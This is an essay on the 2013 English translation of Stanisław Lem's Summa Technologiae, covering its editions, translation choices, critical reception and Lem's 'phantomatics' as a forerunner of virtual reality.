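# The 2013 English translation of Stanisław Lem's Summa Technologiae and its rediscovery

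## The book and its long way into English

In 1964, the Polish writer Stanisław Lem published *Summa Technologiae*, a book of philosophical essays on the long-term future of technology. No complete English translation appeared until 2013, when the University of Minnesota Press published one by Joanna Zylinska, a professor of new media at Goldsmiths, University of London. By then, two of Lem's subjects, artificial worlds and thinking machines, had gone from speculation to working technology.

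Lem (1921–2006) grew up in a family of Jewish origin in Lwów, now Lviv in Ukraine. He survived the Nazi occupation with false papers, working as a car mechanic and welder, and then took a medical degree in Kraków, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Lem, Stanisław*. Abroad he is known mostly for the novel *Solaris* (1961). Zylinska's introduction to *Summa Technologiae* quotes him telling the critic Stanisław Bereś that the *Summa* was the only one of his "discursive books" he was happy with.

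The title is a joke with some ambition behind it. In the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas wrote the *Summa Theologiae*, a compendium of Christian theology, and Lem wanted a secular counterpart with technology in the place of God. What he undertakes on the opening pages is more modest. He will write about whatever "can be guessed and deduced from the premises known to us today", however unlikely it is to come about. The eight chapters run as follows:

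1. "Dilemmas": why forecasts go wrong, and why Lem makes them anyway.
2. "Two Evolutions": living species and technologies compared.
3. "Civilizations in the Universe": the search for intelligent life elsewhere, and the theories then current about it.
4. "Intelectronics": machine intelligence, and the flood of information that threatens to swamp science.
5. "Prolegomena to Omnipotence": how far engineers could go in copying nature and then outdoing it.
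6. "Phantomology": artificial realities that a person could not tell from the real one, and direct intervention in the brain.
7. "The Creation of Worlds": growing knowledge automatically in place of doing research and, at the far end, building universes.
8. "A Lampoon of Evolution": the design faults of living things, the human body included, and what engineers might do about them.

### Two evolutions

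Most of this rests on a comparison between species and machines. Lem begins by describing how a new species develops. It appears unnoticed, small, clumsy and much like its predecessors. It survives at the margins until conditions change, then spreads and splits into specialised varieties. Late in its dominance, when it is under threat, it produces giants, and eventually a few descendants survive only where competition is weak. Lem then apologises for being vague and admits that he has been describing machines too. The first car looked like a horse-drawn coach with the shaft cut off, and the first aeroplane could barely leave the ground. The zeppelins of the 1930s were giants like the brontosaurs. When television threatened radio, radio sets diversified into pocket and hi-fi models, each with its own niche. The tail fins and chrome that fashion put on cars correspond to the peacock's plumage.

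Resemblances like these are entertaining but prove little, so Lem looks for something firmer. He borrows a ranking of systems by their degree of freedom from Pierre de Latil's book *Thinking by Machine* (1956). A hammer has no freedom. A steam engine with a governor regulates its own speed, an animal can change its own programme of action, and a species can rebuild its own body over generations. De Latil puts at the top a system that also chooses the material it builds itself from. His example was a speculative one from cosmology. Lem thinks technology is a better example because engineers can draw on anything the universe contains. If he is right, biological and technological evolution are both self-organising processes under similar laws, and people can study the older one for its methods. The later chapters depend on this argument. Lem's proposal to grow new knowledge automatically, for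 instance, only makes sense if engineers can borrow evolution as a technique.

Lem gives as much space to the ways the comparison fails. Nobody directs biological evolution, and it cannot plan ahead. Every change has to be useful immediately, so evolution can never abandon a faulty design and start over, as an engineer can. Yet it produced extraordinary results from a few elements in tepid water, and chamomile, crocodiles and humans are all built from the same basic cell. Human tools are narrow by comparison. Pliers, drills and hammers each copy a single movement of the hand. Lem concludes that life's technology is far ahead of ours and that the goal is to surpass it, which imitation will not achieve. He does not revere it, though. In *Evolution is not all that*, a post for the publisher's blog, Zylinska lists the vices he accuses evolution of in the book's last chapter, including shortsightedness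 and miserliness.

The vocabulary for all this comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living beings, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. Majewski (2018), in *Between an Animal and a Machine*, traces it to wartime work on calculating trajectories and to seminars at Harvard, where mathematicians, engineers and doctors noticed that the same formulae fitted some processes in both calculating machines and the nervous system. Lem worked through Wiener's *Cybernetics* with a dictionary in a science seminar in Kraków after the war, and by his own account that was how he learned English.

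A thermostat illustrates the main idea. It measures a room's temperature, compares it with the set temperature, and turns the heating on or off. The effect of each action is information that determines the next action, and this loop is called feedback. Homeostasis is the stability that such loops produce, such as a room staying at about twenty degrees when the weather changes. A mammal regulates its body temperature in the same way. Majewski recounts that in 1948 the British psychiatrist William Ross Ashby built the Homeostat, a machine that imitated this ability to recover a balance.

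Lem treats shells, wings, jaws and warm blood as ways for organisms to hold out against their surroundings, and tools as a continuation of the series. While most animals adapt to their environment, people change it, using technologies as their organs for doing so. In his account, the history of civilisation is the widening of the range over which people can keep conditions steady. But he writes that humanity is still about as helpless against a large meteorite or a shift in climate as it was in the last ice age, and that someone able to switch stars on and off could also wipe out inhabited planets.

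### Which *Summa*?

Lem kept changing the book. The first edition had a ninth chapter, on art and technology, which he cut from later editions after the philosopher Leszek Kołakowski attacked it in a review. He made further changes for the 1967 and 1974 editions, and in 1982 he wrote an afterword, "Twenty Years Later".

Zylinska states that she translated the fourth edition, from 1974, and that the 1982 afterword belongs to the fourth edition, but a 1974 printing cannot contain an afterword from 1982. The discrepancy seems to come from different ways of counting the editions. Akademia Zamojska's catalogue record for *Summa technologiae* lists the 1967 volume as the second edition, enlarged, which would make the 1974 edition the third. Zylinska also counts a second printing in 1964, which makes the 1974 edition the fourth. The literary scholar Mariusz Leś (2015), in *Summa technologiae odnaleziona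 w przekładzie* ("*Summa Technologiae* Found in Translation"), cites a fourth, enlarged edition printed in Lublin in 1984. A bibliographic database entry, Author Wars' *Summa technologiae*, describes the Lublin book as based on the 1974 edition.

The main text of the English translation is almost certainly the 1974 text, whichever copy the translator used, though the volume has neither the chapter on art nor the afterword. A sentence in the 2013 translation therefore shows only what Lem had written by 1974. Anyone testing his foresight would have to check the first Polish edition to see whether he had already written it in 1964.

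### Forty-nine years

*Summa Technologiae* was translated into seven other languages before English, according to the list of editions at Lem Wiki's *Category:Summa Technologiae*. It appeared in Russian in 1968, Hungarian in 1972, German in 1976 and Serbo-Croatian in 1977, then in Latvian, Bulgarian and Czech. Lem wrote a foreword for the German version, which is included in Suhrkamp's 2013 e-book of Friedrich Griese's translation.

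The American literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles puts much of the blame on Lem. In her account, as Leś reports it, Lem responded to an offer of translation with bluster, doubting that American translators were up to the task and naming terms that made Hayles think of "the kind of money Hollywood might pay" for the film rights to a bestseller. Hayles was well placed to hear such a story, as one of the three editors of the series in which the translation finally came out. Lem remembered things differently, complaining in a book of interviews with Bereś that nobody in the West except the Germans had dared to translate the *Summa*.

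These two versions can both be true. Lem could have priced an offer out of reach one year and still felt neglected the next. Leś gives neither a date nor a publisher for the offer, so it is hard to say how much of the forty-nine-year delay it explains. The timing partly fits Hayles's story, since the successful commission came in 2009, three years after Lem's death. There is also some evidence that the job frightened people off. Zylinska repeats Lem's anecdote about a young woman who tried to translate the *Summa* and had to give up, and mentions his reputation for sending translators "divorce letters".

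Leś also looks for causes outside Lem's temperament. The Cold War made scientific contacts difficult, and Lem had no university or institute behind him. He was asking specialists in a dozen fields to take him seriously, though he admitted he had no professional training in any of them. The lack of a post is a more persuasive reason than politics, at least from the 1970s on. According to SF Encyclopedia's bibliography, one New York publisher, the Seabury Press, published seven of Lem's books, all fiction, between 1973 and 1977, so the Iron Curtain did not keep him out of American bookshops.

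That points to the cause Leś himself gives most weight, that Lem's stories came first and overshadowed the rest of his work. *Dialogues*, his other early book of cybernetic essays, supports this explanation. It appeared in Polish in 1957 but in English only in 2021, and a quarrel over terms for the *Summa* cannot explain that delay. American publishers had a successful science fiction writer and probably saw little reason to risk publishing several hundred pages of his philosophy.

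Until 2013, English readers had access to only parts of the book. Peter Swirski, a literary scholar who has written several studies of Lem, translated fragments, and the anthology he edited in 1997, *A Stanislaw Lem Reader*, included "Thirty Years Later", a 1991 essay in which Lem looks back at the book. Frank Prengel posted his translation of the first chapter and parts of three others on a university web page in Berlin. Some Western critics relied on translations into other languages. Leś gives the example of Istvan Csicsery-Ronay, who read the *Summa* in Hungarian and wrote about it in English.

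### Zylinska's version

The media theorist Mark Poster approached Zylinska on behalf of the press in 2009. He edited its Electronic Mediations series with Hayles and Samuel Weber, and the *Summa* became number 40 in it, after volumes on videogames, digital art and the philosopher Vilém Flusser. According to NewSouth Books' listing, the hardback came out in April 2013 and the paperback in March 2014. The choice of series meant that a book about biology, physics and engineering appeared in English as a contribution to media studies. Zylinska suited the series, as she had translated academic books before becoming an academic herself. She took advice on the science from several people, including an astrophysicist at Liverpool John Moores University.

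She chose not to update Lem's obsolete science and terms. She also kept his sudden capital letters (Nature, Evolution, History) and his use of "he" for any person of unspecified sex, which he had insisted on with his American publishers. *The Art of Conjecturing*, The New Inquiry's review of the translation, calls the notes minimal and points out that they leave English readers unaware of the changes between editions.

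Hayles, in *Stanisław Lem's Summa Technologiae*, writes that the prose is serious to the point of being "stilted and awkward", and attributes that judgement to the translator. In her introduction, however, Zylinska praises Lem's wit and "linguistic playfulness", conceding only that his baroque manner can frustrate a translator. The text supports both descriptions, sometimes within a few lines. Early in the second chapter, Lem writes a sentence of more than eighty words about the "future-oriented consequences" of technology, then remarks that it was terrifying "in style, not content".

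Lem's coined words were probably easier to translate here than in his stories, because he made most of them from Greek and Latin parts that English shares. *Fantomatyka*, his word for artificial realities that respond to the person inside them, becomes "phantomatics" with little change, and *cerebromatyka*, for altering the brain directly, becomes "cerebromatics". The English spelling of *intelektronika* varies. Zylinska's chapter title keeps the single *l* of the Polish, while SF Encyclopedia and others write "intellectronics", which lets an English reader see the word "intellect" in it.

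Zylinska had harder decisions to make about ordinary Polish words. *Rozum* can mean "reason" or "intelligence", and she chose "intelligence" because astrophysicists and artificial intelligence researchers use it. This makes Lem's argument seem closer to those fields than it might to a reader of the Polish. She translates *Konstruktor*, the usual Polish word for an engineer who designs machines, as "Designer", and warns readers to keep the engineering in mind. The warning is useful because a capitalised "Designer" in an English book about evolution can easily suggest God, whereas Lem's designer is blind and works by trial and error.

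The last chapter of the Polish e-book, Lem's *Summa technologiae* (2019), is titled "Paszkwil na ewolucję". A *paszkwil* is a scurrilous written attack, often an unfair one. Prengel used the cognate in "Pasquil on the Evolution", which is faithful but barely English. Zylinska's "A Lampoon of Evolution" reads naturally and keeps the mockery, though it loses the hint of libel. She translates another heading, "Hodowla informacji", as "Information Farming". *Hodowla* can mean breeding animals or raising plants or bacteria, and "breeding" would have been closer to Lem's idea of letting theories multiply and compete over generations.

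Zylinska mistranslates one section heading in chapter four as "A Megabyte Bomb." The Polish is "Bomba megabitowa," a mega*bit* bomb. A bit, the basic unit of information theory, is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a byte is normally eight bits. Lem was playing on the megaton bombs of the Cold War, using the unit in which cyberneticists measured information. The error doesn't affect his argument, but most readers associate "megabyte" with home computer memory, so it makes a heading from the 1960s sound a couple of decades newer than it is.

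## Reviewers, literary scholars and media theorists

The first English reviewers of *Summa Technologiae* mostly tallied Lem's correct predictions. In May 2013 New Scientist's reviewer marvelled at "how much Lem got right or even predicted". *Forgotten Masterwork*, a note by the Polish literary scholar Jerzy Jarzębski on Lem's official website, repeats the list of successes: artificial intelligence, the theory of search engines, bionics, virtual reality, nanotechnology and the technological singularity, a predicted point at which machines more intelligent than people make change too fast or strange to foresee. Jarzębski was sympathetic to Lem. According to Leś, he had already written in an afterword to the 2000 Polish edition that Lem's ideas had held up amazingly well.

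Prisco's essay *Stanisław Lem's Summa Technologiae portrays a grim and sober singularity*, republished by the science fiction site io9, matches Lem's coined words with modern fields. He thinks some of them would still be in use if the book had been translated into English promptly, and that Google's work would be called "ariadnology", after the thread that guided Theseus through the labyrinth. Reviewers agree in matching phantomatics with virtual reality, but they differ on cerebromatics, Lem's term for a technique for changing the person. Prisco matches it with neuroscience, while the science writer Lee Billings, in Nautilus' *The Book No One Read* (2014), matches it with cognitive enhancement. Neither label quite fits, and a word that reviewers can match with two different fields is weak evidence that Lem foresaw either.

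In *Devourer of Encyclopedias* (Los Angeles Review of Books, 2013), David Auerbach begins with a similar list but treats most of it as secondary. He finds Lem's pages on virtual reality and artificial life "utterly up to date" but calls them "sideshows". He thinks the book is about the limits of human cognition, the workings of evolution, and chance. He draws from these a thesis about control, that society is growing more complex faster than people can learn to regulate it, so homeostasis gets harder to maintain. On this view, people will need technology to help, but any technology simple enough for them to control completely would be too weak to be useful.

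This is a better guide to the book than the lists are, since artificial realities take up only one of its eight chapters and the problem of control runs through most of them. Auerbach also writes well about Lem's criticism of other people's ideas about the future. The physicist Freeman Dyson had suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its sun with artificial structures to make room for a growing population. Lem takes the population problem seriously, but asks why anyone would insist on unlimited reproduction if it meant immobility and the loss of the sky. Auerbach thinks Lem underestimated how readily people would organise themselves over the internet, and he thought in 2013 that machine intelligence had developed much more slowly than Lem expected.

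The New Inquiry's reviewer doubted that the accuracy of Lem's predictions mattered much. Readers have less reason to consult a prophecy once it has come true, so the predictions Lem got right were a poor reason to read the book in 2013. The reviewer valued the book for a fiction writer's habits of mind. Lem's engineers stop "plagiarizing" nature and invent freely, much as a writer of fantastic stories does not have to copy the world. Lem would probably have disliked the compliment, since he insisted that his method was the scientist's and had "very little in common with the artist's method".

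Billings first read parts of the book in 2007, before the full English translation appeared. He was covering the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, an annual meeting of scientists, technologists and entrepreneurs, where he talked to the investor Peter Thiel and the artificial intelligence researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. At night in his motel he read the fragments that Swirski and Prengel had translated, and recognised the topics of the day's conversations. When he asked around, very few people at the summit knew the book, or even Lem. This is one journalist's impression of one conference, but its attendees were the people one would most expect to have read the book.

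Billings liked Lem for asking questions that he thought the technologists were skipping, such as what people would want if they could have almost anything. He also makes a criticism that the other reviewers miss, which is that Lem, for all his grimness, shares an optimism with the transhumanists, who hope to use technology to move beyond the human body and mind. Lem assumes that people will choose a transformed future, and can barely imagine them settling for comfort or going backwards. Prisco quotes a line that supports this reading, in which Lem considers almost anything possible except that our descendants will ever decide to "let things be the way they are now".

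In 2015, Leś called the popular enthusiasm for the translation retrofuturist, meaning that it reflected a fondness for the futures people used to imagine. On this view, readers enjoyed the *Summa* much as they might enjoy a 1960s drawing of a moon base, with the added pleasure of finding that parts of it had since been built. The description fits New Scientist's list and Prisco's glossary. It fits Auerbach less well and Billings hardly at all, since Billings read Lem to understand what was bothering him about the summit. Leś also documents the popular view mostly from Polish sources, including the Polish Wikipedia and Jarzębski's afterword, which are weak evidence about English-speaking readers.

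### Four essays in *Science Fiction Studies*

In November 2013 the academic journal *Science Fiction Studies* published four essays on the translation. Hayles takes the opposite approach to New Scientist's. She thinks the book matters today mainly for ideas that nobody has yet taken up seriously, and because it helps explain Lem's fiction. She pairs it with *The Cyberiad*, Lem's 1965 book of comic fables about robot inventors. Some ideas that he mentions in the *Summa* but dismisses as too much like ungrounded science fiction become the plots of the fables. She argues that Lem held himself back in the *Summa* because he wanted scientists to take him seriously, and that this restraint built up pressure he released in the stories. The dates fit, although a motive like this is hard to prove from the texts.

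Csicsery-Ronay follows the book's themes into two later works. In *His Master's Voice* (1968), scientists try to decode what appears to be a message from the stars, and one of them, Professor Hogarth, voices Lem's doubts about how much humans can know. In *Golem XIV* (1981), a supercomputer lectures people on evolution and on what should come after them. Lem argues for technological evolution in something like his own voice in the *Summa*, but in *Golem XIV* the argument comes from a machine that stands to gain from it, so a reader can discount it accordingly. Csicsery-Ronay admires the *Summa* but also says, in a passage that Leś quotes, that Lem "was not a careful reader of the positions he criticized".

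David Wittenberg's essay is the most ambitious of the four. He argues that Lem never decides whether technology really evolves or its history only looks like that of living things. Early cars, for example, resembled carriages much as a new species resembles its ancestors. Wittenberg considers this indecision a strength, possibly the essence of the book. He finds several narrators in it, some earnest and some joking, and compares them to the copies of Ijon Tichy, the hapless space traveller in Lem's *Star Diaries*, who bicker after an accident duplicates him. He thinks people read this kind of reasoning more to admire it than to use it.

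This works well for the second chapter, where Lem is playing with examples, but less well for the seventh, where he proposes information farming. That proposal depends on a method carrying over from organisms to theories, and if Lem has only a resemblance between the two, the farming will produce nothing. Other critics have treated his reliance on analogy as a fault. In 1969 the Polish scholar Henryk Markiewicz reviewed Lem's next large theoretical book, *The Philosophy of Chance*, and named analogy as one of four "demons" that had taken over its argument. Leś thinks all four are present in the *Summa* too. Lem conceded that giving in to one model after another had led him to contradict himself.

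Leś's broader complaint is that the four essays treat the *Summa* as an accessory to Lem's fiction. Lem had hoped that scientists and philosophers would argue with him and develop his ideas, but he got literary scholars who were interested in the book because he had also written *Solaris*. The complaint is fair, though Leś himself recommends something similar when he suggests reading the *Summa* as one of the many voices in Lem's work.

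### The missing politics

Paweł Frelik's essay is the harshest of the four. He finds the *Summa* "severely compromised" because Lem completely ignores the "social, economic, and political embedding of science and technology". Frelik finds this odd because Lem addresses politics in most of his other writing. According to Leś, Frelik's explanation is that Lem preferred to keep his political views for his fiction. Leś adds two more reasons, the censorship of the time and Lem's disappointment at how readers had received *Dialogues*.

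The New Inquiry's reviewer picks out a passage in which Lem explains tyranny in cybernetic terms. Lem writes that a government that tries to stop a society's swings by force has given up on homeostasis, because it has replaced self-organisation with violence. He says this is how tyranny, absolutism and fascism came about. Publishing that in a one-party state took some courage. The reviewer also notices a debt to Marx in Lem's claim that social systems change because of changes to the means of production, "that is, to technologies".

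Leś also defends Lem against Kołakowski, who reviewed the book in 1964 and called Lem an outstanding ideologue of technocracy, meaning it as a criticism. Leś points out that Lem says in the *Summa* that any form of homeostasis that relies on a governing machine is undesirable. Leś also finds Lem perceptive about society when he does discuss it, as in the chapter on artificial realities.

None of this fully answers Frelik's objection, because a theory of how states turn violent does not explain who decides which technologies get built. Lem usually writes as if "civilization" were a single agent. In a sentence Auerbach quotes, for example, civilization lacks the knowledge to "choose a path knowingly". In 1964, ministries, armies and companies with different aims were making those choices. Leś agrees that Lem left out the social and economic conditions of technology, and suggests that Daniel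 Galouye's novel *Simulacron-3*, also from 1964, is sharper on the subject. Frelik's charge therefore holds in a weaker form. The *Summa* does address politics, but only occasionally and mostly in very abstract terms.

Some admirers have filled this gap for Lem. 421's *Summa Technologiae by Stanislaw Lem*, an appreciation for an online magazine, credits him with foreseeing that some people would get cognitive enhancements and others would not, and that technology tends to widen existing inequalities. It quotes no passage to support this, and Frelik could find nothing of the kind.

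### The theorists

Media theorists have been more interested in where Lem places human beings than in what he predicted. In a May 2013 post on her publisher's blog, Zylinska contrasts him with the French philosopher Henri Bergson, whose *Creative Evolution* (1907) explained the course of life by a vital impetus that keeps producing new forms. Lem needs no such force. In his account, as Zylinska puts it, evolution "just happened". She thinks this makes him useful to scholars in the humanities, who talk loosely about "life" and "entanglement". His account also gives humans no privileged position. They are a passing form, and to some extent a fictitious one, because the unity people see in themselves is only a temporary arrangement of matter. Still, Zylinska concludes that this temporary presence arguably gives them "a unique responsibility".

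Zylinska does not explain in the post how a partly fictitious being comes to have duties. Lem gives an answer in a passage of the *Summa* that Bogna Konior, another media theorist, translates. Evolution could kill and maim without blame because it understood nothing, but someone who learns its methods understands the consequences of using them and so takes on a new responsibility. The duty comes with knowledge and power, whatever the creature's standing in the universe, so this part of Zylinska's reading is closer to Lem than her hedged wording suggests.

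In a chapter for the book *Imagining AI*, Konior (2023) prefers to read Lem as a theorist of technology who belongs with Marshall McLuhan, Donna Haraway and Hayles, writers who ask how technology changes the idea of the human. She warns against turning to him for a gentler alternative to Silicon Valley, as some writers on the ethics of artificial intelligence do with non-Western traditions. She points out that hardly anyone romanticises Eastern Europe in this way, and that Lem tries to look at technology with detachment.

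Konior's later essay, *Existential Technologies*, goes further, building new concepts on two ideas from the *Summa*. One is the "gnostic machine", which Lem describes in two short passages. It would construct theories from more variables than any scientist could handle, and people might not know what to do with the equations it gave them. The other is a passing remark Lem makes while wondering whether people might one day control the inside of the sun. In Konior's English, humans "have not yet grown", and only their capacity for good and evil has expanded.

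Konior adds her own distinction between functional technologies, which people use to help or harm one another, and existential technologies, which change what kind of beings people are. Medicines, weapons and power grids are functional. Language is her main example of an existential technology, because it altered memory, thought and the sense of self. She names two kinds of existential technology. Gnostic technologies produce knowledge without making it intelligible, and she thinks present-day deep learning already does this. "Anthropoforming" technologies alter bodies, reproduction and identity. Lem discusses many of the examples, such as machine matchmaking and the gradual redesign of the species, but the category is Konior's.

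Konior's starting point is the weakest part of her argument. She takes the Polish verb in Lem's remark, *wyogromniał*, to mean growing in moral stature. But it comes from *ogromny*, "huge", and the sentence before it contrasts tiny humans with the mass of the sun. Lem may only have meant that people are still small while their powers have become enormous. Konior acknowledges that he never returns to the thought. Her distinction could still be a good one, but she would have to justify it without relying on Lem.

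Lem has already begun to get credit for the phrase "existential technologies". In *A New Philosophy Of Planetary Computation*, an interview to launch his research programme Antikythera, Benjamin Bratton, a philosopher of technology at the University of California, San Diego, refers to what Lem "called 'existential technologies'", but gives no reference. He then draws a related distinction of his own between instrumental technologies, which matter mainly for what they do to the world as tools, and epistemological ones, which matter because they show people something about the universe that they could not have conceived otherwise, as computer simulations did with climate change. In a later essay on Antikythera's website, Konior presents existential technologies as a concept that she is proposing. Unless someone finds the phrase in Lem's work, it is safer to treat it as his interpreters' term.

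In a centenary essay for the London Review of Books, the novelist Jonathan Lethem goes further, suggesting that Lem could count as one of the founders of media studies. "Forerunner" would be more accurate, because English-speaking scholars built the field partly on McLuhan's *Understanding Media*, also published in 1964, while Lem's book was still unavailable in English.

### Was it a rediscovery?

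Jarzębski's title calls the *Summa* forgotten and Billings's says that no one read it, but neither is true of Poland. Kołakowski published a review the year the book came out, and the journal *Studia Filozoficzne* held a discussion of it in 1965. Leś thinks the story that Lem's early nonfiction drew no response comes in good part from Lem's own complaints. The book also had readers in Russian, German and several other languages long before 2013.

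For English readers, the translation was closer to a discovery than a rediscovery, since they had never had the book. A few knew of it second-hand. A critic in Electronic Book Review used Lem's retrospective essay "Thirty Years Later" to argue that virtual reality was less new than people thought, and credited Lem with describing it first. The critic dates the *Summa* to 1962, two years too early, which suggests how little was known about the book in English. Other writers missed it altogether. Leś points to Kevin Kelly's bestseller *Out of Control* (1994), which treats nature as both a machine and a designer worth imitating, much as Lem does. Kelly never mentions the *Summa*, and refers to Lem only once, for a short story.

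It is harder to say how far the translation changed this, because none of these writers gives sales or citation figures for it. Prisco puts Lem's sales at more than 25 million books, but that figure covers everything he wrote. The remaining evidence is indirect. Majewski's monograph, much of which is about the *Summa*, came out in English in 2018. Konior saw growing interest in Lem by 2023 and pointed to the centenary events and to new translations from MIT Press. Most of those translations were of his fiction, however, and in the same chapter she describes the *Summa* as "less known" than *Solaris*.

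Fairly few people seem to write about the book, too. Hayles co-edited the series that published the translation, wrote one of the four journal essays, and contributed to the MIT Press editions. Konior cites Bratton, whose programme published Konior's work. Lethem had read Lem since he was fifteen but came to the nonfiction much later than the novels. He doubts that a book this dense and dry could have sold as well as those of the popular futurists Buckminster Fuller and Alvin Toffler, even if it had arrived on time.

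On 6 December 2025, more than twelve years after the translation appeared, Bratton recommended the *Summa* to his followers online as "the most amazing book you have never heard of". Such recommendations tend to exaggerate a book's obscurity, but he evidently expected this one to be persuasive. It led a writer for 421 to return to Lem and write an enthusiastic article about the book. The article's headline wrongly places the *Summa* in the Soviet Union.

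## Did Lem foresee virtual reality?

Chapter 6 of the *Summa*, "Phantomology", opens with two questions. The larger is how to build a reality with laws different from ours for the intelligent beings who live in it, which Lem mostly leaves to chapter 7. The smaller, which phantomatics is meant to answer, is whether engineers could give a person an artificial reality that they could not tell from the ordinary one.

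Lem starts with an experiment that produces only a limited illusion. A man sits on a veranda smelling a rose while a machine records every impulse in his sensory nerves. Later he lies in a tepid bath in a dark room, and the machine plays the recording back into the same nerves. He sees the sky, the rose and children playing. But when he decides to get up and go into the garden, he reaches for the stair rail and grabs air, because the recording contains only what he felt while sitting still. Lem considers this still a kind of cinema, since the man can't affect what he perceives, like a newcomer to the theatre who shouts advice to Romeo. In his view, science fiction writers who imagine future films as electrodes on the head have changed only how the film reaches the viewer.

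Phantomatics proper is "a feedback art". The machine supplies sensations, reads the impulses the brain sends to the muscles, and adjusts the sensations to match in a split second. If a visitor to a pharaoh's throne room turns his head, the machine detects the signal to his neck muscles and shows him the back of the room. Nobody could write out in advance everything a visitor might do, so the programme has only a theme, such as Egypt under the eleventh dynasty, and a store of facts from which the machine makes scenes as he needs them. Lem takes encouragement from dreams, in which one sleeping brain produces crowds who talk back and surprise the dreamer.

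He also names several neighbouring technologies:

| Lem's term | What it does | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Peripheral phantomatics | Feeds artificial signals into the sensory nerves and responds to the person's movements | Climbing the Alps, or hunting as a shark |
| Central phantomatics | Stimulates the brain centres that produce pleasure or ecstasy | Rats that pressed a pedal up to 8,000 times an hour to shock their own brains |
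| Cerebromatics | Alters the brain itself, and so the person | Turning a bank clerk, Mr Smith, into Napoleon |
| Teletaxy | Links a person's senses and movements to a double in a real, distant place | Exploring a volcano's crater from Warsaw |
| Phantoplication | Lets many people share the sensations of one body, which they cannot steer | A thousand people running the same marathon |

Central phantomatics has a misleading name. It is closer to a drug than to a better phantomat wired straight into the brain, and Lem says it could never be an art. Peripheral phantomatics is the part that resembles virtual reality, and it controls only the facts that reach the brain. Mr Smith can look in a mirror and see Bonaparte's face, but he still cannot speak French. To make him really Napoleon, someone would have to rebuild his brain, which Lem considers practically murder because one person disappears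 and another takes over his body. Doing this gradually would still eliminate Smith, just as removing a haystack a few blades at a time still eliminates the haystack.

### The drawer that sticks

Lem considers whether a person inside the phantomat could discover that the experience is an illusion. He first suggests doing a hundred squats, because real muscles tire and imaginary ones do not, but a better machine could make the person pant by adding carbon dioxide to the air. A more promising test uses private knowledge. Suppose a man comes home from the phantomat and suspects that he has never left it. Only he knows that one of his desk drawers sticks, so if it sticks now, he is very probably at home. Instead it slides out, and he takes this as proof that his wife is an illusion. But she tells him that a carpenter fixed the drawer that morning, so he still can't tell whether he is at home.

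The test fails because the machine doesn't need any information about the drawer. It only needs a believable excuse, and the wife could have called in a carpenter in real life too. The man can't rely on a friend for help either, because the friend may be part of the vision, in which case anything the man confides will improve the deception. Lem concludes that a person can think it highly probable that the world around him is real, but can never be certain.

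The philosopher Paisley Livingston (1996), in *From Virtual Reality to Phantomatics and Back*, raises an objection with a very similar example. A man visiting a friend expects to see a long scratch on the friend's CD player. To fool him, the machine has to show the scratch even if the real player has none, because it must match the house as he believes it to be. Livingston infers that perfect phantomatics would require mind-reading, which Lem ruled out. The carpenter example partly answers this objection, since the machine can get a detail wrong if it can explain the mistake. But Lem admits that anything unusual will arouse suspicion, and an afternoon among familiar things would require a great many such explanations. A simulation of ancient Egypt would be safer, because the visitor has no memories of it.

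Philosophers have long discussed a similar case, Descartes's evil demon, who deceives a person about everything. They usually take it as a threat to knowledge, because the demon's victim would have mostly false beliefs about the world. *The Metaphysics of Stanisław Lem’s Phantomatic Worlds* approaches Lem through the philosopher David Chalmers, who rejects this conclusion. Chalmers thinks that someone in a perfect simulation has mostly true beliefs about a world made of computation. His view is most convincing for a person who has always lived in the simulation. It is much less convincing for Lem's customer, who bought a ticket to enter one and now wrongly believes that he is looking at his own desk.

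### The quarrel with Kołakowski

Leszek Kołakowski's review, "Informacja i utopia" ("Information and Utopia"), came out in November 1964. *Kołakowski i Lem* (Kolwas 2010), a Warsaw master's thesis on the quarrel, identifies three main complaints: that Lem mixed sound information with fantasy so thoroughly that readers might not be able to tell them apart, that he believed technology could in principle solve every real problem, and that he exaggerated what cybernetics could do, especially for culture. Kołakowski counted the perfect illusion among the fantasies. In a passage that Majewski quotes, he wrote that the real technological dreams in Poland were of telephones that could connect Warsaw with the suburb of Pruszków, and razor blades that shaved.

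Kołakowski objected to phantomatics in his 1964 review, so the central idea must have been in the first edition, though some of the details could have been added later.

In 1991, when virtual reality was in the news, Lem replied to Kołakowski's review with "Thirty Years Later", an article in the Polish magazine *Wiedza i Życie*. About half of it was quoted from the *Summa*. As evidence, Lem cited a simulated helicopter flight to Seattle, so vivid that a passenger might reach for the airsickness bag. He also cited a rule at W Industries, a British maker of virtual reality machines, that staff could not drive for half an hour after a simulated drive. He was angry that Kołakowski had reprinted the review without revising it.

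Lem was also disappointed, Leś reports, that the American writer Howard Rheingold had received a large advance for a book on virtual reality. It is easy to sympathise, but Rheingold was hardly taking Lem's place, since he was reporting on laboratories and machines that existed by then, for readers who could not have bought the *Summa* in English.

Kołakowski answered in the same magazine. According to Kolwas, he said that he had never denied that illusions could improve. He had only called fantastic an illusion that nobody could tell from reality, and the new machines did not provide one. Anyone who wanted an erotic encounter with the young Greta Garbo, with no sense that something was wrong, would have to wait. Kolwas sides with Lem and treats the driving ban as evidence that people can confuse the two worlds. I think the ban is evidence of something, but not enough to support that conclusion.

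A driver who has just left a simulator may have poor balance and the wrong reflexes, but he still knows that he is standing in a car park.

Livingston agrees with Lem that philosophers have no special authority over what engineers will build, but he finds that "Thirty Years Later" shifts between two claims. One is that machines will someday produce a perfect illusion, which nobody has confirmed. The other is that machines can imitate some sights and sounds, which is close to confirmed but raises none of the puzzles about drawers and carpenters. Lem later conceded much of this. Majewski quotes an article, collected in a 1996 book, in which Lem admits to "triumphalism" and compares phantomatics to a new Mercedes and existing virtual reality to a steam-powered three-wheeler from 1769.

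Later headsets weaken Kołakowski's mockery, since people can now buy an artificial world that responds to them. They do not refute his narrower claim, because none of them produces a world that users would mistake for reality. No headset could answer his other two complaints, since better displays cannot settle whether every human problem has a technical solution.

### Who was first?

A writer in Philosophy Now credits Lem with a theory of simulation, including virtual reality, "earlier than most Western scientists", but storytellers had the idea long before him. In Stanley Weinbaum's "Pygmalion's Spectacles" (1935), a professor invents goggles that show a film with taste, smell and touch, and promises that the characters will reply to the viewer. The hero falls in love with a woman in the film and seems to talk with her. The professor later explains that he had recorded the hero's side of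 the conversation too, leaving a gap only for his name. By Lem's standard the hero is in the same position as the man on the veranda, although Weinbaum clearly understood the appeal of a film whose characters reply.

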